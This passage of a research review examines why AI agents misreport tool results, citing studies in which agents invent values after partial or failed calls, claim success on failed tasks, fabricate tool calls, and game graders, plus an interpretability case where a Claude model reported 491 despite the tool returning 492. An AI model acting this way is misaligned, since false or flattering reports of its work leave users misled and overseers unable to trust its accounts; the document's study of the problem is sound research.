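Fabrication rates also varied between agents, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference is modest. In their analysis, the fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variance comes from something else, presumably the tasks and chance. Still, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial results.

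### Changing only what the call returns

Different faults tend to occur with different tools and tasks, which could explain some of the pattern. Kaynar and colleagues therefore reran 27 tasks, changing only what the targeted call returned. Each version had 324 runs.

| What the call returned | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading partial result | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
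| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

This is the best evidence in either study that the content of the reply causes the misreports. It also shows, unlike the overall rates, that the explicit message raised the number of correct answers but didn't make agents more willing to admit failure. Honest failures were about equally common in all three versions. Correct answers most likely rose because agents that knew the data was missing found it another way. In Sethi and colleagues' test there was no other way to get the data, so an agent that recognised the failure could only report it.

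The empty result is a problem for the simplest version of the view. Like the partial result, it arrives with no error message, yet agents fabricated only about 4 points more often after it than after the explicit denial. Malformed output also comes without an error message, and in the main experiment agents fabricated about as often after it as after a denied permission. The missing error message evidently did little harm here when the agent could see that the reply was empty or broken, but the partial result was harmful because it looked complete.

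The two studies seem to contradict each other about replies that are cut short. These were the least harmful unannounced failure under Sethi and colleagues' operator-style prompt, at 3.5%, but the most harmful fault for Kaynar and colleagues. The difference is where the cut falls, because a cut is dangerous when what is left is enough to produce an answer. In the revenue example, the remaining rows still add up to a total, whereas in the bank example the reply would end before the balance and leave the model without a number.

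DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with the partial result and never with the explicit denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% and 33%. Llama seems to get many of these tasks wrong whatever the tool returns, which is another reason to want the error rate for runs without a fault.

### What the retries show

Kaynar and colleagues also considered whether agents invent answers because repeated retries of a broken tool have failed, but their data suggest otherwise. When retrying couldn't fix the fault, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs where they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of runs where they repeated it three or more times. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2% ended in an honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues attribute most of the fabrication to silent ingestion instead.

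The retry figures are weaker evidence for silent ingestion than they look. A partial result never fails visibly, so every run with one falls into the group with few retries, and runs with partial results have the most fabrication. The decline in fabrication from 20.7% to 7.0% may therefore reflect the type of fault rather than retrying. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at denied permissions and login errors, the fabrication rate was 11–15% however often the agent retried.

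For partial and malformed results, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated the faulty call. In 554 of the 609 runs where the fault occurred, agents repeated the call at most once, and the researchers take this to mean that the agents accepted the data as valid. But an agent that notices a problem might sensibly try a different tool, and repeating the call in this testbed would only have returned the same bad data. Only 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in fabrication. In the rest, the agent reached the right answer or reported a failure, so it must often have noticed the problem or avoided its effects.

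The payload experiment better supports silent ingestion, because agents went wrong particularly when the faulty data looked usable. Neither study directly measures whether an agent noticed the fault. The closest evidence is that fabrication rose when Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, which suggests that reasoning gives agents a chance to catch bad data.

### Failures that nobody injected

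Researchers designed nearly all of these faults, and tools in ordinary use may fail in different ways or at different rates. Reports from working systems suggest that missing data, at least, is common. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a deployed harness that shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. Within the shortened results, one field reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another reached it almost every time. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, found missing data or fields more often than any other problem, in 38 cases.

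Some tools even give false information about what they covered. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a document search that checked only the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, its reply said it had searched the full text. If an agent then wrongly told the user that the phrase wasn't in the document, it couldn't have detected the mistake from the reply.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do after a real failure of this kind. They gave 12 models access to live commercial services, including one that searches for people by department. The service accepts 18 department names, but its description gives only one example, "executive". When asked to find engineers or information security staff, the models chose sensible terms that the service doesn't recognise. The service then returned zero rows with a success status, as if no such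 people existed.

This happened at the end of 94 complete runs. In 41%, the agent told the user that there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. It invented a figure in 12%. Agents tried another term in 11 runs but never found one that worked. For information security, the accepted term was "it", but the models kept trying synonyms such as "cybersecurity". In most of the 94 runs, the agent hedged in some way, unlike the models in Sethi and colleagues' study.

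The invented figures are the clearest examples of an agent filling a gap from its own knowledge. After a search for engineers returned nothing, one model answered that about 5–7 million people work in engineering roles at US companies. It recommended a labour database for precise figures but did not mention the empty result. A single model produced eight such figures, most of the 12%, so this kind of invention seems to be specific to particular models. Wrongly reporting an absence was more than three times as common.

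*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) reports longer inventions in an experimental version of a travel company's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the model itself wrote the table of flights shown to the user. Sometimes the search component never started, so the model had no flight data. In one such run, the user asked for flights from London to Rome for less than 10,800 points. The agent listed two, at 10,000 and 9,500 points, but neither existed. The stored search results that the agent should have received contained 27 suitable flights, all at 7,500 points.

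The user then asked for morning departures, for flights with at least two seats, and for the cheapest one, and each time the agent filtered the flights it had invented. In another run, the agent invented two flights from New York to London for under 30,000 points. When the user raised the limit to 87,499 points, it added three more, on airlines that plausibly fly the route. These values came from the model's expectations about such flights, adjusted to fit the request. After the first turn, the invented table was in the transcript, where the agent could mistake it for real data. In this way, filling a gap can lead to the confusion over sources that the source-monitoring view describes.

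Hoang checked 1,306 turns in which the agent displayed flights. The model had received some flight data in 1,275 of them, and in 1,245 of those it displayed only real rows. In another 25 it garbled identifiers in tables that were otherwise real. In the remaining five it had received cash fares but not the flights priced in points that the user wanted, and it made up a table of those. It never replaced a table it had received with an invented one. In all 31 turns without any data, the flights it displayed were invented. The original prompt partly caused this by teaching the model to fabricate, but 19 of the 31 turns came after Hoang had fixed the prompt. This is strong evidence that, in this system at least, whole invented tables come from missing data and not from a conflict between the data and the model's expectations. However, no tool had run in those 31 turns, so they don't show how the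 model responds when a tool fails.

### Failing to notice that something is missing

If a tool returns only half the rows and an agent adds them up, the agent has failed to notice that some are missing. It hasn't confused its expectations with the tool's output, because the numbers it used all came from the tool. If most misreports after failed calls are like this, the studies of failed tools have little to do with agents mistaking their expectations for results.

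Part of this objection is clearly right. The $32,000 total contains no guess about revenue. The only expectation is that a successful query returns all the rows. That is usually true, and most software encourages people to assume it. A careful person could make the same mistake with the same spreadsheet.

Independent evidence suggests that language models are poor at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 69.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention can't easily pick out a gap, because a missing line leaves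 no tokens to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. These models are old, but an agent's task is in one way harder, because it has no complete copy for comparison.

Graders also have difficulty noticing what is missing. In a study of clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a checking panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A grader that saw only the agent's $32,000 total and the rows it was calculated from would find that they agree. Kaynar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers with the known correct total.

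But a failure to notice missing data can't explain everything. Redacted values produced the highest dishonest rate in Sethi and colleagues' study, even though they are marked by a placeholder, the kind of marker that helped Fu and colleagues' models. The model in Sethi and colleagues' study could tell that the payloads were unusable, since requiring it to declare whether the retrieval had succeeded brought the dishonest rate below 1%. Without that requirement, it often didn't act on what it could recognise.

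The false reports of absence are different again, because the model's own knowledge should have prevented them. Let π be the chance that there are truly no matching records, and β the chance that a query returns nothing even though there are some. Assuming that a query always returns nothing when there are no records,

$$P(\text{no records} \mid \text{empty result}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\beta}$$

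For defects at one station in a factory, π might be 0.2 and β 0.05. An empty result then makes it 83% likely that there were no defects, so the agent's conclusion is reasonable, though wrong. For engineers at US companies, π is practically zero, so an empty result almost certainly means that the query failed. Yet one of Li and colleagues' agents told the user that nobody works in engineering at US companies. It trusted the tool over something it surely knew, much like the agents that accepted "11" as the name of the German chancellor. This is the reverse of substitution, and a stronger expectation would have helped.

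Even current models accept incomplete records, and noticing the problem doesn't always stop them. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data work on company databases, the agent has to count the location reports that a courier app sent in January. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier is waiting for a job, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. In 29 of 47 completed runs, the agent gave the number of reports in the database, 13,575,751, although the app had sent about 14.5 million. In the only run that passed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used gaps in the reports' ID numbers to work out how many were missing.

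GPT-6 Astra checked the times of the reports and recognised the mismatch. It wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, then submitted the count as its answer. The term "silent ingestion" does not fit this case, because the agent saw the fault and said so. Something else must have led it to submit the count.

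## The view that training rewards reports that look complete

GPT-6 Astra recognised that its count of courier reports was incomplete and submitted it anyway, possibly because its training had rewarded submitting a number. In reinforcement learning, a person, a program or another model scores the model's outputs. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether "1,450 pumps" came from the stock database or from a guess, but it can easily tell whether the report contains a number or a notice that the lookup failed. If it scores reports with numbers higher, the model learns to supply a number whatever the database returned.

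This view often combines three claims that need separate evidence: agents report results they don't have, training makes them do so more often, and they do it because they are trying to please. Counting false reports can show that the behaviour exists. Showing that training increased it requires comparing differently trained models. Neither method shows what a model was trying to do.

### Pleasing the user and looking finished

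Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The familiar form concerns opinions, as when a user shares a poem they are proud of and the model praises it more than it deserves. Training on human preferences probably encourages this, because people comparing two responses often prefer the more agreeable one.

Sycophantic completion is the same tendency in reports about work. A customer who asks for a refund wants to hear that it went through, and an agent can say so without having issued it. This is harder for a grader to catch than flattery, because anyone can judge praise of a poem by reading the poem, but checking "your refund has been processed" means looking at the payment records.

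Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. When they gave it requests beyond its abilities, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written, it sometimes reported that it had done the work. A reward model, which scores responses during training, can't detect whether the reasoning followed the procedure. They argue that a response that reports following the procedure will therefore score higher than one that reports not following it.

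A reward for looking complete might explain some reports that sycophancy doesn't. In Li and colleagues' test of live commercial services, agents told users who were looking for engineers that there were none. The users can't have hoped for that answer, but it is a complete one.

### Why a guess scores better than an admission

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is almost certain that its guess is wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way.

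They propose that graders tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3. Admitting ignorance scores 0 under both rules in the table.

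| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, wrong answers cost nothing | Average score, wrong answers cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the stock database is down and the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that exactly 1,450 pumps are in stock, right-or-wrong grading favours writing 1,450. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

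This explains why a model might guess, but not why it would credit the guess to the tool. A grader that checks only the number would give "The database is down, but my guess is 1,450" the same score as a report that claims the number came from the database. False attribution raises the score only if the grader also rewards reports for looking well sourced. The argument is also a weak explanation for invented bank balances, which are almost certain to be wrong, unless the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers.

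Graders do sometimes accept wrong answers. Let q be the chance that the grader accepts one. The grader then accepts a guess with probability p + (1 − p)q, which replaces p in the rule above. For an invented balance p is about zero, so inventing one raises the expected score if q is above t. Suppose that a grader without access to the tool record accepts 80% of plausible balances. Inventing one then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, even though a rejected answer loses 3. A penalty for wrong answers works only as well as the grader can recognise them, and to recognise a wrong bank balance the grader has to see what the tool returned.

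The proposal also relies on the model estimating fairly well how likely it is to be right. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* suggests that training can weaken this ability. Reinforcement learning on decisions about when to call a tool narrowed the gap in uncertainty between the models' right and wrong decisions, so they made more overconfident mistakes.

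The scoring argument explains fabrication better than it explains substitution. If the database returned 1,187, the agent can complete its report by copying that number, and writing 1,450 instead wouldn't make the report look more complete. However, a grader that compares answers with a fixed key can reward substitution. When a tool's result contradicts an answer that the model has probably memorised correctly, such a grader rewards the model for reporting the memorised answer and doesn't penalise it for attributing that answer to the tool.

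### How often agents claim success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs of eight models on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and a program checks whether the task ended in the right state. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani searched their last messages in those runs for claims of completion, such as "all set", and for admissions, such as "I cannot", and classed messages with both or neither as unclear.

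| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Agents claimed success in 616 failed runs, or about 6% of all runs. The share of each model's failed runs in which it claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was 30–35% for the two Claude models.

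Some of these claims may have been true. Advani searched failed runs for completion language but didn't compare the claims with the tool records. An agent that changed a booking and said so would count as a false success if the airline's rules didn't allow the change. Advani's hand labels for 200 of the failures matched the automatic labels in 91.5% of cases, but that mainly confirms that the search recognises claims of success.

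In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate apps for things like email, music and shopping, and enter an explicit "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% were marked "success". The models, which include GPT-4o, are old, and Advani had to exclude two agent designs that entered "success" every time they finished. Many of the remaining agents may have believed they had succeeded. They claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, perhaps because easy tasks give fewer signs that something has gone wrong.

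Advani also tested how well language models can grade such runs, which bears on q. Five models judged about 300 runs from tau2-bench under various instructions. In random pairs of one false success and one real success, the best combination of model and instructions rated the false one as the likelier failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In pairs of one false success and one honest failure, the judges rated the honest one as the likelier failure 70–82% of the time, although the agent had failed in both. Training with graders like these would teach models to claim success.

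Advani attributes the bias to confident wording, but it persisted when the judges saw only the customers' requests and the tools' outputs, with none of the agents' own text. The judges must therefore have reacted to more than the wording. An agent that admits failure may often have changed nothing in the database, so its run would look unfinished even without its words.

### Tool calls that never happened

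In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no tool to run. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a small forum test of five models, contains a similar case. The test asked Qwen3-32B for Apple's current share price without giving it any tools. The model reasoned that it needed a price tool, concluded that it had one, and answered $193.67 without making a tool call.

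The example is clear, but the test has only 6–14 trials per condition, too few to rank the models. Llama 4 Scout falsely claimed to have used a tool at the same rate as Qwen3, although the post describes Qwen3 as failing and the Llama models as passing. That rate, 16.7%, could be a single trial out of six.

Anthropic's newer models appear to invent results and misreport their work much less often than earlier ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes earlier models writing out both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run. On prompts that call for an ability the model lacks, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. In a related test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a dishonesty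 rate of 4.6% for the newer generation and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, citing Anthropic's system card. Both are second-hand accounts of Anthropic's tests of its own models, though the improvements are large.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure covers more than misreported tool results, so a model could improve on it without misreporting them any less often.

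### Whether training increases the behaviour

Models make things up before any grader has scored them. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pre-training alone leads to errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A high rate of invention after reinforcement learning is therefore little evidence that reinforcement learning caused it, unless the rate was lower before.

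*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models and found more false answers on three sets of questions after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long written reasoning. The paper hypothesizes that the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer, but the questions don't involve tools. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces hallucination. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one study found that it reduces hallucination when it follows fine-tuning on examples and increases it when used alone. Another found that it often increases hallucination in either case.

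In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with tools. They collected requests that each need one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tool or an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted it as a hallucination if the model called a tool that doesn't exist or tried to use the unsuitable one. This differs from misreporting a result, because no suitable tool returns one. But a model that invents a tool may also invent its output.

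Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool-use tasks with the same data and the same reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other acted directly. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned first.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an unsuitable tool | Reward on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
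| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasons first, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasons first, then trained to prefer honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The reward alone can't explain why hallucination without a tool rose by 55 points in one version and 7 in the other. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned first also learned its tasks much better, so training had changed it more overall, which may account for some of the extra hallucination. Yin and colleagues called the relationship between reasoning and hallucination causal in their 2025 preprint. In the final paper they mostly call it an association, though they still say in places that reinforcement learning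 for reasoning inherently increases this kind of hallucination.

Hallucination also rose after the model was trained on school maths problems that involved no tools. The model can't have picked up a habit of calling tools from those problems, so a more general tendency to press on with an answer seems a more likely cause. A newer reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, did far better on the same test. Without a tool, it hallucinated in 5.1% of cases with reasoning switched off and 8.8% with it on, so training a model to reason doesn't have to produce rates around 90%.

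The last row of the table shows that hallucination depends partly on which responses training favours. Yin and colleagues trained the model to prefer admitting that the tool needed for a request was missing over inventing the tool and its output. Hallucination fell by about a third, but the model also did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. This doesn't show that the usual rewards caused the false claims, because training can reduce a behaviour that it didn't cause.

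Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, examined the reward itself. They describe the usual reward for agents that do research with search tools as

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where R_format is the score for well-formed replies and tool calls, R_answer is the score for a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither score depends on whether the agent used what the search returned. An agent can therefore search for show, answer from memory and collect the full reward, which Ma and colleagues call tool-call hacking. Their alternative requires the agent to name the passages it found useful, and rewards valid citations and answers that agree with the retrieved evidence.

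If an agent searches only for show, changing the search results shouldn't change its answer. But the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments adopted 68% of the false answers that researchers planted in search results, so many agents don't fit that description. Even if this kind of reward does produce tool-call hacking, the behavior may be uncommon in models with broader training.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a grader that can't see the tool record. Yin and colleagues varied the reasoning and kept the reward fixed, while Ma and colleagues changed both the reward and the format of the agent's replies. To isolate the effect, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, including some with failing tools, and change only the grader. One grader would see only the final report, while the other would also see the tool record and deduct points for values it doesn't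 support. Researchers would then test both copies and the original model on unfamiliar tools that fail. If the copy graded on reports alone invented more values than the original, and the other copy didn't, the reward would be the likely cause.

### Whether the model aims to please

Even a clear effect of training wouldn't show that a model aims to please the user, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit without giving the model any representation of the habit's purpose. If sycophancy were the cause, invented values should lean towards what the user hopes for. When a query for a defect count fails, a factory manager who wants to show that quality is good would hope for a low count, while a buyer who wants to prove that parts are faulty would hope for a high one. An agent that invented the same count for both would be completing the report rather than flattering the user.

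Some false claims do not please the user. One user of o3 complained that the model claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents it had read in 36 seconds, although a fast answer would have pleased the user more. The model may have written what a human assistant would say. Training could also have encouraged the claim if a grader rewarded signs of thoroughness, so the example is evidence only against the idea that the model was trying to please the user. Qwen3 seems more likely to have been confused when it invented a share price, because it wrote in its reasoning that a price tool was available.

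Both explanations fit the low rate of false success in telecom. The simulated customer in that domain can check the state of the phone independently, so an agent trained to give convincing reports might be more careful about what it claims. But the customer can also alert the agent to its failure by saying that the phone still doesn't work. Advani doesn't claim to know the cause, because only one domain has this feature and it produced just 15 false successes.

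There is better evidence that models sometimes consider how a grader will score them. In reasoning OpenAI published from a test about falsified logs, a model speculated that the scoring might use a language model "to evaluate believability". In another test, the model discussed what to answer to "maximize final reward". OpenAI notes that in the first example the model refers to both an evaluation and a training environment, so it is unclear which it believed it was in. Both passages are about scores rather than a user's satisfaction, and neither concerns tool results.

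The most relevant result on failed tools comes from Sethi and colleagues, whose model almost stopped giving dishonest reports once it had to declare whether the retrieval had succeeded. An agent trying to please the user could still have declared a success and invented the balance. The model rarely did so, which fits a habit of filling in whatever the report format requires better than a desire to please.

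## Whether the model knows that its report is wrong: evidence from inside the network

A transcript can show that a report is false without showing whether the model registered that it was false. An agent that reads 1,187 and writes "The database shows 1,450" may have made a mistake or may have meant to mislead, and the transcript would look the same. In one case, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the network for evidence of which it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) both describe this case.

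### The tool that returned 492

During an automated audit before Opus 4.6's release, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes misreported tool results that were wrong or surprising, typically saying that the tool had returned the expected value. They then traced one example, in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the conflict.

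The first analysis turned up features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers suspected that the model was lying. A feature is a recurring pattern in a network's activations that seems to stand for one concept. Anthropic finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations h at a token from a short list of patterns:

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

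Here b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each a is the strength of that pattern at the token. The list of patterns is very long, but at any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature after the texts in which it is strongest and the words it makes more likely.

To find out where the 491 came from, the researchers computed an attribution graph, an estimated map of which features caused an output. They also produced written descriptions of the activations at individual tokens.

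| Place in the transcript | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The user's question | An "ends in 91" feature, before any tool call |
| The tool's result | An "ends in 92" feature |
| Just before the reported number | Attention to both values, with more weight on the earlier one |
| The reported 491 and the tokens after it | Signs of deception and false information, absent from the tokens before |

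The model had worked out 491 while it was still reading the question. When it later wrote the number, both that earlier answer and the tool's result influenced the choice, and it wrote 491.

A small difference can decide such a contest. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{P(491)}{P(492)} = e^{\,z_{491} - z_{492}}$$

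Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attention to the earlier answer adds 3 to the score for 491 and attention to the tool's output adds 2 to the score for 492. If the scores are otherwise equal and no other number is likely, the model writes 491 about 73% of the time and 492 about 27%. The same model could therefore report the tool's output correctly on another run.

The timing of the deception features matters because a model writes one token at a time. The activations at "491" don't exist until the model has written that number, so they can't have caused it and can only affect what the model writes next.

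Anthropic found two more signs that the model registered the mismatch. One came from an activation oracle, a language model that reads another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models to answer questions about activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). In one example, an oracle identified the secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Anthropic's version wrote free-form descriptions instead. For the token after "491", one of its descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response."

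For the other sign, the researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote things like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

### Error or deception

Anthropic concludes that the model gave the false report because it attended to the earlier answer, not because it intended to deceive, and that it recognised the discrepancy afterwards. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, hallucinations, and statements that a model knows to be false but makes without meaning to mislead anyone.

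Smith and colleagues also separate strategic deception from conditioned responses. A dog may learn that whining by the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner wrongly thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent believes, and would play differently against someone likely to see through the bluff. Training could have taught Opus 4.6 to smooth over odd tool results in the way the dog learned to whine. This would fit the view that training rewards reports that look complete, and it would differ from both a simple retrieval error and a plan to mislead.

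Several things favour Anthropic's reading. The earlier answer is enough to explain the number, and the signs of deception appeared too late to have caused it. It's also hard to see what the model would have gained from deceiving the user, who received the right answer to the arithmetic problem and was wrong only about what the tool had done.

The same model also shows a related failure that seems unlikely to be intentional. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe runs in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem, although its own written calculations kept giving 24. They suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer during training. If so, a model can give a memorised answer even after openly working out a different one.

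Anthropic's reading explains why the model wrote "491" better than it explains why the model didn't correct it. If the model registered the discrepancy when it wrote "491", it could have added that the tool had returned 492. A person who misspeaks, notices and says nothing has begun to mislead, even if the slip was innocent. The same is true of the model only if its representation of the falsehood could influence what it wrote next, and neither account includes a test of this.

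The setup also gave the model an opportunity to hide the tool's mistake, because under the system prompt, tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons. The prompt did include an instruction to report results accurately. But the prompt might also have led to a false report without any deception, by making the model less likely to quote raw output or by drawing its attention away from the tool. Few ordinary agents work under such instructions, so the case may not be typical.

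The case counts against the idea that the network had lost the tool's result or blended it with its own answer, because the two values were still separate, one at the question and the other at the tool's reply. The model also hadn't written down an estimate that it could later mistake for tool output. The case fits best with the view that a model's own answer can outweigh the tool's. However, the graph doesn't show whether the network, at the moment of writing, had any record of which value was the tool's.

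### How far to trust the instruments

The two accounts describe the same investigation, so the second does not confirm the first independently. The tool that the system card calls an activation oracle was evidently an early natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns the activations h at one token into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the activations. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

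$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The published autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. This score rewards texts that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true.

Many of the claims in these texts are false. When the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 described activations from ordinary passages, about 64% of its claims about the passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about particular people, places or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur over several tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, and nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

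An experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives more reason for caution. Before the main training, the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from descriptions in which Claude guesses what a model reading the text would be thinking about. The experiment varied these descriptions. When every description included an added sentence about destroying Carthage, training removed it within 100 steps. When the descriptions were deliberately false, the finished autoencoder still recovered 68% of the variance, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. With sensible descriptions it recovered 70%, but even then the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

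A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quote the last token correctly, which helps the reconstructor more than the rest of the text does. Anthropic's autoencoder is much more accurate than either of the two in the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that its descriptions of the 491 case are wrong. The timing is also hard to explain as a quirk of the autoencoder, because a fixed tendency to mention deception would appear before the answer as well as after it.

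The verbaliser's output may also reflect its own inferences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an activation oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, which makes such tools hard to evaluate. In the 491 case, a verbaliser that recovered from the activations that the tool had returned 492 and the assistant had reported 491 might describe the report as deceptive, even if the model under study did not represent it that way. This problem affects the sparse autoencoder's features less because they come from simple arithmetic on the activations. But a deception feature can respond to any text that contains a false statement, including one made by somebody else.

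The lack of earlier signs of deception is weaker evidence than it seems. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions of the neighbouring tokens did not mention this suspicion. If the method can miss a thought the model has just written down, it could also miss a plan to deceive. The results also depend on which layer the autoencoder reads. Researchers had trained another model to exploit flaws in its graders. An autoencoder at one layer found references to those flaws, while one at a later layer found only some of the resulting habits.

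Attribution graphs have different weaknesses. They leave out whatever their features fail to capture. They also estimate a feature's effect from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a tiny change, so removing the feature could have a different effect. Neither account includes the more direct test of suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and seeing whether the model then reports 492.

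The simulated user's doubts are suggestive, since a real user who couldn't see the tool's output would have little reason to ask about it. But people often ask chatbots "are you sure?", and Anthropic doesn't say how often the simulated user asked this when the tool had really returned 491.

### How models choose between the prompt and their memory

The conflict between 491 and 492 resembles one that researchers have studied in small open models, between a fact the model remembers and a false statement in its prompt. These experiments are much easier to control and repeat, but the researchers usually ask the model for the truth rather than for what the prompt says, so a model that answers "green" after reading that grass is purple hasn't misreported anything.

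In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) examined how a claim's apparent authority affects whether a model relies on context or memory. Some prompts said that the grass is "definitely purple", and others called this an unverified rumour. Each prompt then asked for the colour of the grass. To find an "authority direction" s, they took prompts in which the claim was true and subtracted the average activations for rumours from those for confident claims.

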